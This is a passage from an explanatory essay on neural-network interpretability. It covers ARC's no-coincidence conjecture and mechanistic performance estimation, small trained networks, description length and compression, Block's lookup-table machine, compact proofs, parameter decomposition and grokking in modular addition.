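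ARC can accept both points. It isn't surprising that some program stops after 100 steps, so the principle does not require a reason. And the advice in the conjecture need not be a proof. The remaining dispute is about how long a reason can be. A circuit might have property P because of some structure that takes exponentially many bits to describe, or that no fast program can check. Such a case would refute ARC's conjecture but not Gowers's informal principle. ARC's researchers have sampled small circuits with the property and found obvious structure in them. This somewhat supports the conjecture, but small circuits have little room for complicated reasons.

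The conjecture appears to have remained open through 2026. If NP and coNP were equal, the verifier would exist, so a disproof of the conjecture would also prove that they differ, and hence that P differs from NP. Whether P differs from NP is still an open question, so any disproof so far would have to rest on an unproved assumption. ARC doubts that mathematicians could prove the conjecture from the standard axioms even if it is true, because they could not rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

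### From circuits to networks

If the principle does apply to networks, a network's good performance is strong evidence of structure, because such performance would be nearly impossible without it. A failed search for structure does little to weaken that evidence, because the search would be quite likely to fail whether or not the structure was there. On this view, someone who concludes from opacity that a successful network has no structure has ignored the better evidence.

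But a table of stored answers is also a structure, and it accounts for good performance on the stored questions. ARC expects an explanation of a language model to include many separate facts the model has learned, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". The principle therefore doesn't favour a general algorithm over memorised answers, and it doesn't show that any internal state is a representation.

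Even if an explanation exists, people may not be able to find it. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher accepts that, in the worst case, obfuscation could make it hopeless to analyze finished weights. ARC plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. The researcher admits that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of identifying and using structure, and says that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

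ARC's explanations also differ from interpretations in the usual sense because people need not be able to read them. The explanation of a network could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided that a program could use it. ARC wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, and does not think it safe to assume that people will understand the structures responsible. ARC could therefore be right that every successful network has an explanation even if no person can interpret the networks.

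Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, try to narrow the gap between random reversible circuits and real networks. They show that wide networks with random weights give nearly independent outputs for different inputs if and only if the activation function in each neuron averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The usual activation function is never negative, so it meets this condition only if a constant is subtracted from it. For networks that meet the condition, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new version of the conjecture, in which the surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs whose n entries are each 1 or −1 gives an output whose n entries are all negative.

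As Dunbar and Aaronson state it, this property is too common. Each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of an all-negative output, so if the outputs are independent, about 37 per cent of random networks have the property by chance. No verifier could then accept all of those and still reject 99 per cent of random networks. Checking only half of the output numbers would fix this, because an average of 2^(n/2) inputs would then violate the property. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. They think that if it is true, that would be evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and if it is false, that would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common.

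### Estimating performance without sampling

To test these ideas on actual networks, ARC needs a way to tell whether it has explained one. The usual way to measure a network's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count the correct answers. This shows how accurate the network is but not why. ARC instead looks for a mechanistic estimate of performance, meaning one deduced from the network's structure.

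Sampling and mechanistic estimation can give different estimates from the same observations. Suppose a network with 20 input bits appears from its structure to output 0 on average, but outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs tested. Sampling gives an estimate close to 1 for the average output. A mechanistic estimator counts only the 100 inputs it has checked, so its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, until somebody explains why the other inputs should behave in the same way. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but the main idea is that the estimator does not generalise from examples.

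ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle. If a sampler estimates a network's average output by running it on N random inputs, the expected squared error is V/N, where V is the variance of the output. According to the principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well in roughly the same computing time, given advice not much longer than the list of weights. To stop the advice from stating the answer, ARC requires the estimator to do well on average over many randomly chosen versions of the question.

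Knowing a model's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate how often it fails. Suppose a model fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce a single failure. An estimator that uses the three conditions can measure the probability of each one separately, with about a million runs each, and multiply the results.

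ARC has had its clearest success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the known distribution of the inputs and use the weights to calculate the average activation of each neuron in the first layer, how the activations vary together, and higher-order statistics. They repeat this for each layer up to the output, without running any inputs through the network. For random networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best methods had a squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling did with the same amount of computing. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

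Trained networks remain an open problem for these methods, which rely on the weights being random, whereas training selects weights that work well together. A good mechanistic estimate is not evidence that a network computes anything interesting, because the methods also give good estimates for random networks that do not.

### Networks with 10 and 32 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) presents a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time and update a small set of hidden neurons after each. They then score every position and output the one with the highest score.

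The smallest network ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets this wrong about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. In that version, after both numbers are read, the first neuron holds the amount by which the second number exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't. The second neuron does the same with the numbers swapped. For the list 5, 3, the neurons hold 0 and 2, and the positions score −2 and 2, so the network correctly chooses the second position.

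The trained network does nearly the same thing with less tidy weights. The difference between its two scores is a times the first number minus b times the second, where a and b are positive. If a and b were equal, the network would always be right. Their values depend on which of six regions the input is in. In four regions, a and b differ in the direction that makes mistakes impossible. In the other two, they differ by only about 1 part in 2,048, and ARC used this difference to calculate the error rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of lists to estimate the rate as accurately.

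ARC also judges explanations by surprise accounting, which measures unexplained coincidence in bits. A yes-or-no check with even odds costs one bit, and finding that something with a 1 in 2,048 chance is true costs 11. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus whatever surprise remains once the explanation is known. For the smallest network, almost nothing remains, and the explanation costs about 40 bits:

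| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden neurons is larger than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to the weights. An explanation that needs more coincidences than training could have produced leaves out something that connects them. ARC thinks 40 bits is plausible here, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It did not measure the selection independently, so its conclusion that the network is fully understood is partly a judgement.

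The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Checking every region separately would already take too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle several regions together. Its estimates roughly matched sampling, and ARC believes it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than before. It also hand-built an improved version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

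### The 432-parameter network

ARC then studied a network with 16 hidden neurons that takes a list of ten numbers as input and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so ARC instead tried to work out what individual neurons do, and found approximate descriptions of five.

Two of these neurons keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the maximum before the latest number arrived, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. For the list 2, 9, 4, 7, they go through these states:

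| Number read | Earlier maximum | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |

At each step, the network adds the two values to get the new earlier maximum. A third neuron holds the overall maximum minus the latest number, which is 2 at the end of this list. The remaining two neurons make similar comparisons, but each leaves out one recent number when calculating the maximum.

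These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because the one that differs from the rest gives both the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. Leaving out each number of 2, 9, 4, 7 in turn gives maxima of 9, 7, 9 and 9, so the largest number is in second position and the second-largest is 7. ARC used this idea to build by hand a network with 22 hidden neurons that calculates all ten leave-one-out maxima for a list of ten numbers. It is right 99 per cent of the time.

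The hand-built network does not explain the trained one, which has only 16 hidden neurons, too few to contain a neuron-for-neuron copy of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match them to anything in its own design. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and ARC did not work out how the small errors add up. It therefore could not deduce that the network should be right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC says that a mechanistic estimate for this network as good as sampling would be a major breakthrough, and has challenged other researchers to produce one.

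Several commenters on the post accepted the challenge. One found that four neurons, three of them among ARC's five, closely follow a formula based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and on how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in the input these neurons receive from the previous step, though only about 95 per cent in some subsets of the data. The commenter did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

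Keane made more progress on that question. Replacing every number except the largest two with zero raised accuracy to 100 per cent, so the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads the list, and that its angle encodes a position. A smaller correction depends on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Removing almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy.

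Someone replied asking Keane to turn this into a mechanistic estimate by deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which neurons are active at each step after a large number arrives. Given these, the rest of the calculation is linear, with a separate linear map for each of the 90 possible pairs of positions. This is a considerable advance on the five neurons, but Keane did not derive an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd, but it is about random networks, so success there would not meet this challenge.

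### How much depends on ARC's standard

The network is tiny, its weights are public, its task takes one sentence to describe, and researchers can run it on as many lists as they like. They still have not fully explained it, which shows that a network can be opaque without having billions of weights or a difficult subject. The network is also a counterexample to the idea that opacity is a sign of depth, since a few lines of ordinary code can find the second-largest number in a list without error.

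The same network shows that a model can be hard to explain as a whole and still contain structure that researchers can find. They have found a running maximum, comparisons with it and a code for positions, and the network uses at least some of these to reach its answer.

How badly they have failed depends on the standard. ARC requires a mechanistic estimate to be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of arithmetic, which is demanding because sampling takes so little compute for a network this small. Measuring the accuracy to within about half a percentage point takes some 1,800 random lists, or around five million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The estimate also has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that a lucky guess can't succeed.

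A mechanistic estimate must account for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. Knowing that the network tracks the largest number and encodes positions as angles may explain why it usually succeeds, but it doesn't explain why it succeeds 95.3 per cent of the time rather than 90 or 99. The exact figure depends on the combined effect of many small imperfections. Lillicrap and Kording want a description that a person can hold in mind, and those imperfections might be the first thing such a description leaves out.

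ARC defends its strictness by pointing out that large language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand such a model fully should be able to understand these networks first. This is a good argument against claims of full understanding, but it is weaker against researchers who want to know which algorithm a model uses for some task, or whether a particular internal state is a representation. They can often answer these questions without predicting the error rate.

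The work so far also has not shown whether this network has learned one general method or many special ones. Keane's 90 linear maps all follow from the same 432 weights, although they might look like 90 separate rules and would contain about 23,000 numbers if written out in full.

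## Compression, short descriptions and lookup tables

Keane's 90 linear maps may look more complicated than the 432 weights behind them only because they take longer to write out. People's intuitions about whether a system is deep, trivial or understood often depend on the length of its description, and mathematicians have defined several kinds of length precisely.

### Shortest descriptions

Consider two strings of 32 digits:

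01010101010101010101010101010101

01101000111001011101000100110110

Suppose a description in some simple language is either 0 followed by the whole string, or 1 followed by a six-digit repeat count and the block to repeat. The first string has a nine-digit description: 1, then 010000 (16 in binary), then 01. The second string doesn't repeat a block, so its shortest description has 33 digits, one more than the string.

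The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and stops, in a fixed general-purpose programming language. Another language might have a one-letter command for a particular string, but changing the language changes any string's complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This matters little for long strings. Most strings hardly compress because there are too few short programs. Fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

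No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print a string with a complexity of over a million bits. But that short program would itself describe the string in under a million bits, which is a contradiction. Producing a short program for a string shows that it is compressible, but failing to find one does not show that none exists.

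Minimum description length is a more practical relative of Kolmogorov complexity. It selects the hypothesis H about some data D that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, has an example that shows how this works, a frame of 900 dots printed as five black bars with some of the dots wrong. A verbatim copy takes 900 bits. If nine dots are wrong, a short rule for the bars and a list of exceptions, at ten bits each, take little more than 90. If a quarter are wrong, such a list would be longer than the frame, but an efficient code for the errors needs about 730 bits. If half are wrong, the rule saves nothing.

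Neither measure depends on how long a program takes to run. In 1988, the physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth, which is the time the fastest program takes to produce a string, counting only programs at most a few bits longer than the shortest one. Both strings above are shallow, because a program can quickly repeat "01" or copy out the second string. A list showing which of a billion chess positions are wins with perfect play is probably deep. A short program could produce it from the rules of chess by exhaustive search, but would take an extremely long time.

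A list of coin tosses looks as patternless as the chess list but has almost no logical depth, so opacity alone does not show depth. People who take it as a sign of depth may be thinking of examples like the chess list.

### Short, findable and followable

A short description can exist even if nobody can find it. A pseudorandom generator is a program that expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long series that looks random. As Dennett points out, anyone who receives the generator's description can reproduce the whole series. With a 256-bit seed, the shortest description of a billion digits of output might be only a few thousand bits long. But as far as anyone knows, someone who has only the output of a good cryptographic generator would need an astronomical number of guesses to find the seed.

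People can also have a short description that they can't follow. ARC's 432-parameter network describes its function far more briefly than a table of its answers to every list would, but nobody can fully explain the network. A telephone directory is the opposite, because anyone can follow it but no description of it is much shorter than the directory itself.

Interpreters usually want a short description that they can find and understand. They may fail because no short description exists, because they missed it, or because they have it but don't understand it. Only the first reason would be a fact about the system alone.

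### A system as its own simplest description

A system might also do something impressive and have no description shorter than itself. John von Neumann raised this possibility in a 1948 lecture at the Hixon Symposium, published as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had proved that a finite network of idealised neurons can carry out any behaviour that people can describe completely and unambiguously in words. Von Neumann asked whether it is always practical to do the reverse and describe a given network's behaviour in words.

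It is easy to describe how to recognise an ordinary triangle, but the description gets longer and vaguer as we extend it to triangles with curved sides, with incomplete sides, or made only of shading. Recognising triangles is also a tiny part of the general ability to see that one shape resembles another. Von Neumann suggested that the simplest way to define this ability might be to list the connections of the visual brain, in which case the visual brain would be "the simplest description of itself".

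If this is true of a trained network, any complete account of its function in words will be at least as long as the network. Interpreters could still give an approximate account that ignores borderline cases, or an exact account of some parts. Von Neumann thought people could describe each element of the behaviour separately, and doubted only that they could describe the whole. Similarly, a language model's neurons may be easier to describe individually than together.

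Von Neumann suggested, but did not prove, that a system may have no description shorter than itself. This would be hard to prove for a particular network, because failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that none exists. Such a system can still have concepts; the brain in von Neumann's example has a concept of resemblance that is too rich to state more briefly.

Von Neumann still believed that scientists would need a new logical theory to understand the nervous system. New concepts can make descriptions shorter, although defining them also takes space. The philosopher Manolo Martínez helped develop an account of patterns based on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one string when given another. Conditional complexity is useful for thinking about interpreters because they start with different knowledge. An engineer who already knows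 what an adder is can describe the MOS 6502 more briefly than someone who has to define an adder first.

### Compression as the mark of a real pattern

Dennett's frames are part of an argument about whether beliefs are real, which runs roughly as follows:

- Prediction succeeds only where there is some order to exploit.
- Data contain a real pattern if they have a description shorter than a verbatim copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".
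- By attributing beliefs and desires to people, we can predict much of what they do from relatively little information.
- Beliefs and desires are therefore real in the way that patterns are.

One objection is that any data can be given a short description by naming them, for example "frame F". Dennett replies that the naming system has to work for every possible frame. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible frames, so the names would need up to 900 bits, as many as a verbatim copy.

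Dennett also wants patterns to be recognisable by some observer, which creates another difficulty. The output of a good pseudorandom generator contains a pattern by the second premise, but no realistic observer could detect it. Changing the notation can also hide a pattern. Dennett suggests writing a noisy frame in hexadecimal, with one symbol for every four dots. Without noise, the result would begin FFC00FFC00 and still look regular. With a quarter of the dots wrong, only about a third of the symbols would be unchanged, and most people would see no pattern.

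The criterion is also permissive, because several rules with different exceptions can each shorten the same data. Dennett accepts that all of them describe real patterns. A more serious problem for interpretation is that a pattern in behaviour does not identify an algorithm. Merge sort and selection sort produce the same sorted lists, so no description of those lists can distinguish the two algorithms. The criterion can help identify an algorithm only if the data include the system's internal states.

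Millhouse (2021) proposes a different test, which makes difficulty of interpretation part of the definition. On this view, a physical system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can faithfully interpret it as having that pattern. This excludes interpretations in which the pattern comes from the interpretation and not from the system. With a long enough list of arbitrary pairings, someone could interpret the ticks of a clock as the steps of a chess program, but the list would be as complicated as the steps.

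If Millhouse is right, one kind of difficulty is evidence about the system, namely the length of the interpreting program rather than the time people spend looking for it. That length depends on what the program may use. In the earlier example, an engineer replaced a layer's 1,000 numbers with random mixtures. A program that unscrambled them from scratch would have to contain about a million numbers. If the program can use the network's own weights, a few instructions are enough to recover what the next layer receives, because the next layer already undoes the mixing.

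### Compression as understanding

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that one person understands a subject better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate description.

The argument starts with a student who memorised a long proof about a system of logic and would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step. An experienced logician can rebuild the proof from the rules of the system and the general strategy. Although the student might be able to recite more on the day of the exam, the logician can produce more from less memorised material. Wilkenfeld concludes that understanding consists in this ability, which is not merely one of its effects. The account also explains how people with limited minds can understand complicated things, since the description they store can be much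 simpler than the thing.

Some compression seems to add no understanding. For example, a computer could shorten the proof by noting that one symbol appears 12 times in a row. Wilkenfeld replies that the account is about people, who could hardly memorise a proof that way. This answers the objection but makes the account harder to apply to neural networks, which may store information in ways that no person would.

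Wilkenfeld also considers 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. If a tenth-degree polynomial fits them all exactly, it needs 11 coefficients, while the quadratic needs three coefficients and 22 corrections. On Wilkenfeld's account, the polynomial therefore gives a better understanding of these 22 points, even if it would predict new ones badly. Wilkenfeld accepts this, but adds that the quadratic gives a better understanding of the points' place in the wider world. Similarly, the best compression of a network's training examples may not be the best compression of everything the network might encounter.

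A further objection is that a child can know that a parent is late because a meeting ran long without compressing anything. Wilkenfeld replies that the account only compares degrees of understanding. An adult who has sat through such meetings can infer more from the same fact and so understands the lateness better. *Compressing Graphs* treats what a person understands as a graph that can be compressed. This combines Wilkenfeld's idea with the view that understanding depends on how a subject's parts fit together.

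### A readable machine that understands nothing

The lookup-table machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) is a useful test of these ideas. Block imagines programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people always replies sensibly. They might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After each new message, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far.

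Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply. Since the machine still behaves sensibly, Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The machine's algorithm takes three sentences to explain, and its table is in plain English. If Block is right about its intelligence, a system can be perfectly readable and understand nothing. The machine also scores low on Wilkenfeld's account, because it stores everything it can say. But it lacks understanding because it only looks up replies, not because it is readable. It would still lack understanding if somebody encrypted the table.

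The table also shows why the description length of a function is a poor guide to the algorithm that computes it. Suppose the programmers worked out the replies from a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. A fairly short program would then generate the whole table by applying the theory to every possible conversation. The machine's function therefore has a short description, even though the machine computes it by looking up replies in the table.

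### Whether the size of the table matters

Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words, which gives about 10^1,500 conversations of 100 sentences. A table listing them all could not fit in the observable universe. Block replies that a machine using such a table only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity for sensible conversation. Amending the definition to require that a system avoid this explosion in size would concede Block's main point, because it adds a condition about internal processes.

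*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes the lookup table as a way to minimize computation if enough memory is available. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) notes that people decide that someone is conscious after a limited exchange, for which he allows a generous 10²⁰ bits. A table of all such exchanges would be finite, so some program could hold any of these conversations. Opponents of AI who say that no computer could pass such a test must therefore argue that it would need too much time or memory, or too long a program.

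Aaronson attributes a stronger argument to critics of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program could converse without understanding:

- A giant lookup table would not understand its replies, but it is irrelevant because nobody could build one.
- A program that conversed equally well and was small enough to build would have to be compact and efficient.
- The best explanation of such a program's success would be that it has representations of abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason.

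Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it. If it is correct, two programs that compute the same function could differ in whether they are sentient because one has polynomial size and the other exponential size.

The argument is more convincing as a point about evidence. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, far too few to list 10^1,500 conversations. If it can respond sensibly in most of them, it is not using Block's table. We can infer this from its size and performance without interpreting it.

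But the third step is much less secure, because ruling out a complete table leaves many other possibilities, including a smaller table supplemented by rules. Block imagines such a machine, which uses a few stored conversations and a "bag of tricks" and does only as well as an ordinary, easily bored person. Block also describes a computer that predicts someone's replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in their body. This computer doesn't need an enormous table, yet Block thinks it is not intelligent. Searle's critics could reply that it does contain representations, in the brain it simulates.

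### Why well-compressed data look like noise

If understanding is compression, understanding a network means compressing the network itself, which is separate from the network's compression of its subject. The better the network has compressed its subject, the less regularity may remain in the network for us to use.

A small code shows why. Suppose messages use four letters, with A making up half of them, B a quarter, and C and D an eighth each. A simple code uses two digits per letter: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A more efficient one gives common letters shorter codes: 0 for A, 10 for B, 110 for C and 111 for D. The message AABACABD then becomes:

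| Code | Result | Zeros and ones |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits per letter | 0000010010000111 | 11 and 5 |
| Shorter codes for common letters | 00100110010111 | 7 and 7 |

The first version has more zeros than ones, a regularity that a better code can remove. If the letters are independent and have the stated frequencies, the second code's output is statistically identical to a series of fair coin tosses. It is also harder to read from the middle, because the reader doesn't know where each letter begins. A perfect code leaves no regularity in its output, since any that remained could be used to shorten it further.

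Efficient coding can therefore make a system harder to interpret without removing any information. Superposition, if networks use it, would be a less extreme example. But a network that had memorised random labels might also look like noise, so we can't tell from noisy appearance alone whether a network has compressed information or just stored it.

Perfect compression is also fragile. If the first digit of the efficient message changes from 0 to 1, its first three letters, AAB, become BB. In the Hixon lecture, von Neumann made a similar comparison between sending a number of about a million as 20 binary digits and sending it as a million pulses. The digits are far more compact, but an error in one of them can ruin the result, whereas missing one pulse hardly matters. Nerves signal pressure by the frequency of their pulses, which is closer to the second method.

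Von Neumann concluded that safety requires redundancy. Trained networks seem to have a lot of redundancy, since researchers can often remove parts without destroying their performance. Near-perfect compression is therefore unlikely to be why they are hard to interpret, although partial compression may contribute.

### Compact proofs

Researchers have also tried to use length to judge interpretations. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns interpretations into proofs that a model has at least a certain accuracy. It measures a proof's length by how much computation the proof needs. To be valid, a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves out.

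They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The models had one attention layer and no layers of neurons, and were right 99.92 per cent of the time on average. Their mechanism is simple to describe. The models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they give the number one smaller, and copy what they attend to.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
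|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million lists | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Separate the model's paths and check only lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining separate effects | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because these models, if they are right on certain simpler lists, must also be right on the more varied lists made from the same numbers. Across 102 kinds of proof, shorter ones generally required more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, those whose simplifications were closer to the real model gave better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a test of both an explanation's accuracy and its simplicity.

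Much of the shortfall in the 70.2 per cent guarantee comes from assuming the worst about small errors, so it does not mean that the interpretation is 30 per cent wrong. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of a model's matrices separately, the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and they had no short explanation of why the errors did not build up. They suggest proving what typically happens instead of what must happen, which is close to ARC's approach.

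### Parameter decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, apply minimum description length to a network's weights. They look for components that add up to the original weights, where each component is as simple as possible and each input needs as few of them as possible. For example, if a model has learned that the sky is blue, one component might hold that fact even if its weights are spread across several layers. Removing that component should then change the model's answers about the sky but not unrelated ones. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, with small errors.

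*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) pursued the same aims with a more scalable method, which removes random combinations of components during training. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Each basic piece is a matrix made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A 768-by-3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a piece of that size can be described with only 3,840 numbers.

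The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, and each token needed an average of 205. Many of the pieces had recognisable roles. But when the researchers kept only the pieces rated important, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. The short description therefore leaves out much of what the model learned.

A lookup table can defeat this method too. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate component for each training example that perfectly reproduces the model's output on that example alone. Only one component would be active at a time, but the components would not show how the model works. To exclude such cases, the researchers require the output to stay the same when any combination of supposedly unimportant components is wholly or partly removed. An invented component would usually fail this test, because leaving it in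 would interfere with the output on other examples.

During training, a search procedure looks for the most damaging combination of parts to remove. The finished decomposition withstood a short search fairly well, but not a long one. The measured difference between its predictions and the original model's rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance is necessary, since a thorough search can exploit faint interference between parts that hardly matter, but they have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough.

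They also point out that a short description of the weights in use is not the same as a short description of the computation. The pieces interact through the model's neurons, whose outputs are not sums of the pieces' effects, so two hundred simple pieces could still take part in a very complicated calculation. Nobody yet has a general measure of how simple a piece's contribution to that calculation is.

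## General algorithms and collections of heuristics in trained networks

A general algorithm is a single procedure that a network applies to every input in a task, whereas a heuristic is a rule that gives right answers for a limited range of cases. A network with enough heuristics can still be right about every case. Many people assume that networks with tidy mechanisms have general competence and networks with messy ones lack it. Researchers can check this assumption in networks that they have reverse-engineered.

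### Addition on a clock

Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because a clock starts again after 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. Each number is given as an arbitrary symbol, so the network has to learn even that 5 comes after 4 from the examples.

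The main network had one layer, with 512 neurons. Its algorithm is easiest to follow on an ordinary clock, with 10 + 5 as the example:

1. Place each number on a circle. Ten is at 300 degrees and five at 150. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for ten, and −0.87 and 0.5 for five.
2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

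   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The results are 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The angles add up to 450 degrees, but a full turn changes neither the cosine nor the sine, so no separate step is needed to subtract 12. The algorithm then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. Three o'clock is at 90 degrees and scores 1, two and four score 0.87, and nine scores −1.

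On a single circle with 113 positions, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, too close to the right answer's score of 1 to separate them reliably. The trained network therefore uses five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions apart. The right answer scores 1 on all five. An answer that is too high by one scores 0.71 on the first circle and less than zero on the others. If the circles count equally, its total is about −2, compared with 5 for the right answer.

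Nanda and colleagues first suspected this algorithm because the network's activity rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They then found that the weights connecting the neurons to the output consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula using a single frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variation in activity.

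The strongest evidence came from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse. Keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the parts that the explanation left out were slightly harming the predictions. Removing the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

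### From memorising to generalising

The network did not start with this algorithm. It soon got all its training pairs right but still failed on pairs it had not seen. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the finished algorithm to look for it earlier in training. At each stage, they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on its training pairs with those frequencies removed.

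| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies | Low |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | The clock mechanism forms, and the answers to training pairs increasingly depend on it | Still low |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers disappear | Rises to nearly 100 per cent |

The memorised answers disappear because of weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight. The clock mechanism produces the same answers with smaller weights, so training eventually favours it. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar pressure did not generalise. With enough training data, accuracy on seen and unseen pairs improved together.

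For thousands of passes, the network contained both memorised answers and a growing general mechanism. A real network can therefore be a mixture of the two, although the example in the first section treated them as rival hypotheses. Anyone judging this network by its test accuracy after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had only memorised, when most of the general mechanism was already there.

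In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how far networks can be compressed during this change. Trained weights contain a lot of random noise, so an ordinary compression program shrinks a network that has memorised to almost the same size as one that has generalised. They first removed the noise by rounding the weights and simplifying the matrices as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a fixed amount, then compressed what was left. This gave 30 to 40 times better compression than using the raw weights.

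In all four operations tested (addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113), the network's compressed size rose while it memorised and fell as it generalised. Networks trained without any pressure towards simplicity kept a large compressed size and never generalised. This fits the idea that a rule has a shorter description than a list of answers.

DeMoss and colleagues' result doesn't show that becoming simpler caused the networks to generalise. Their training method directly penalised complicated weight matrices, which accounts for some of the shrinkage. The theory that links compressed size to errors on new data also gave no useful guarantee, because even the smallest networks were too large for the number of examples. The result also depended on the compression method. With rounding alone, the researchers could not see complexity rise and fall in networks trained on addition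 and subtraction with ordinary weight decay.

### Clocks, pizzas and networks that nobody has read

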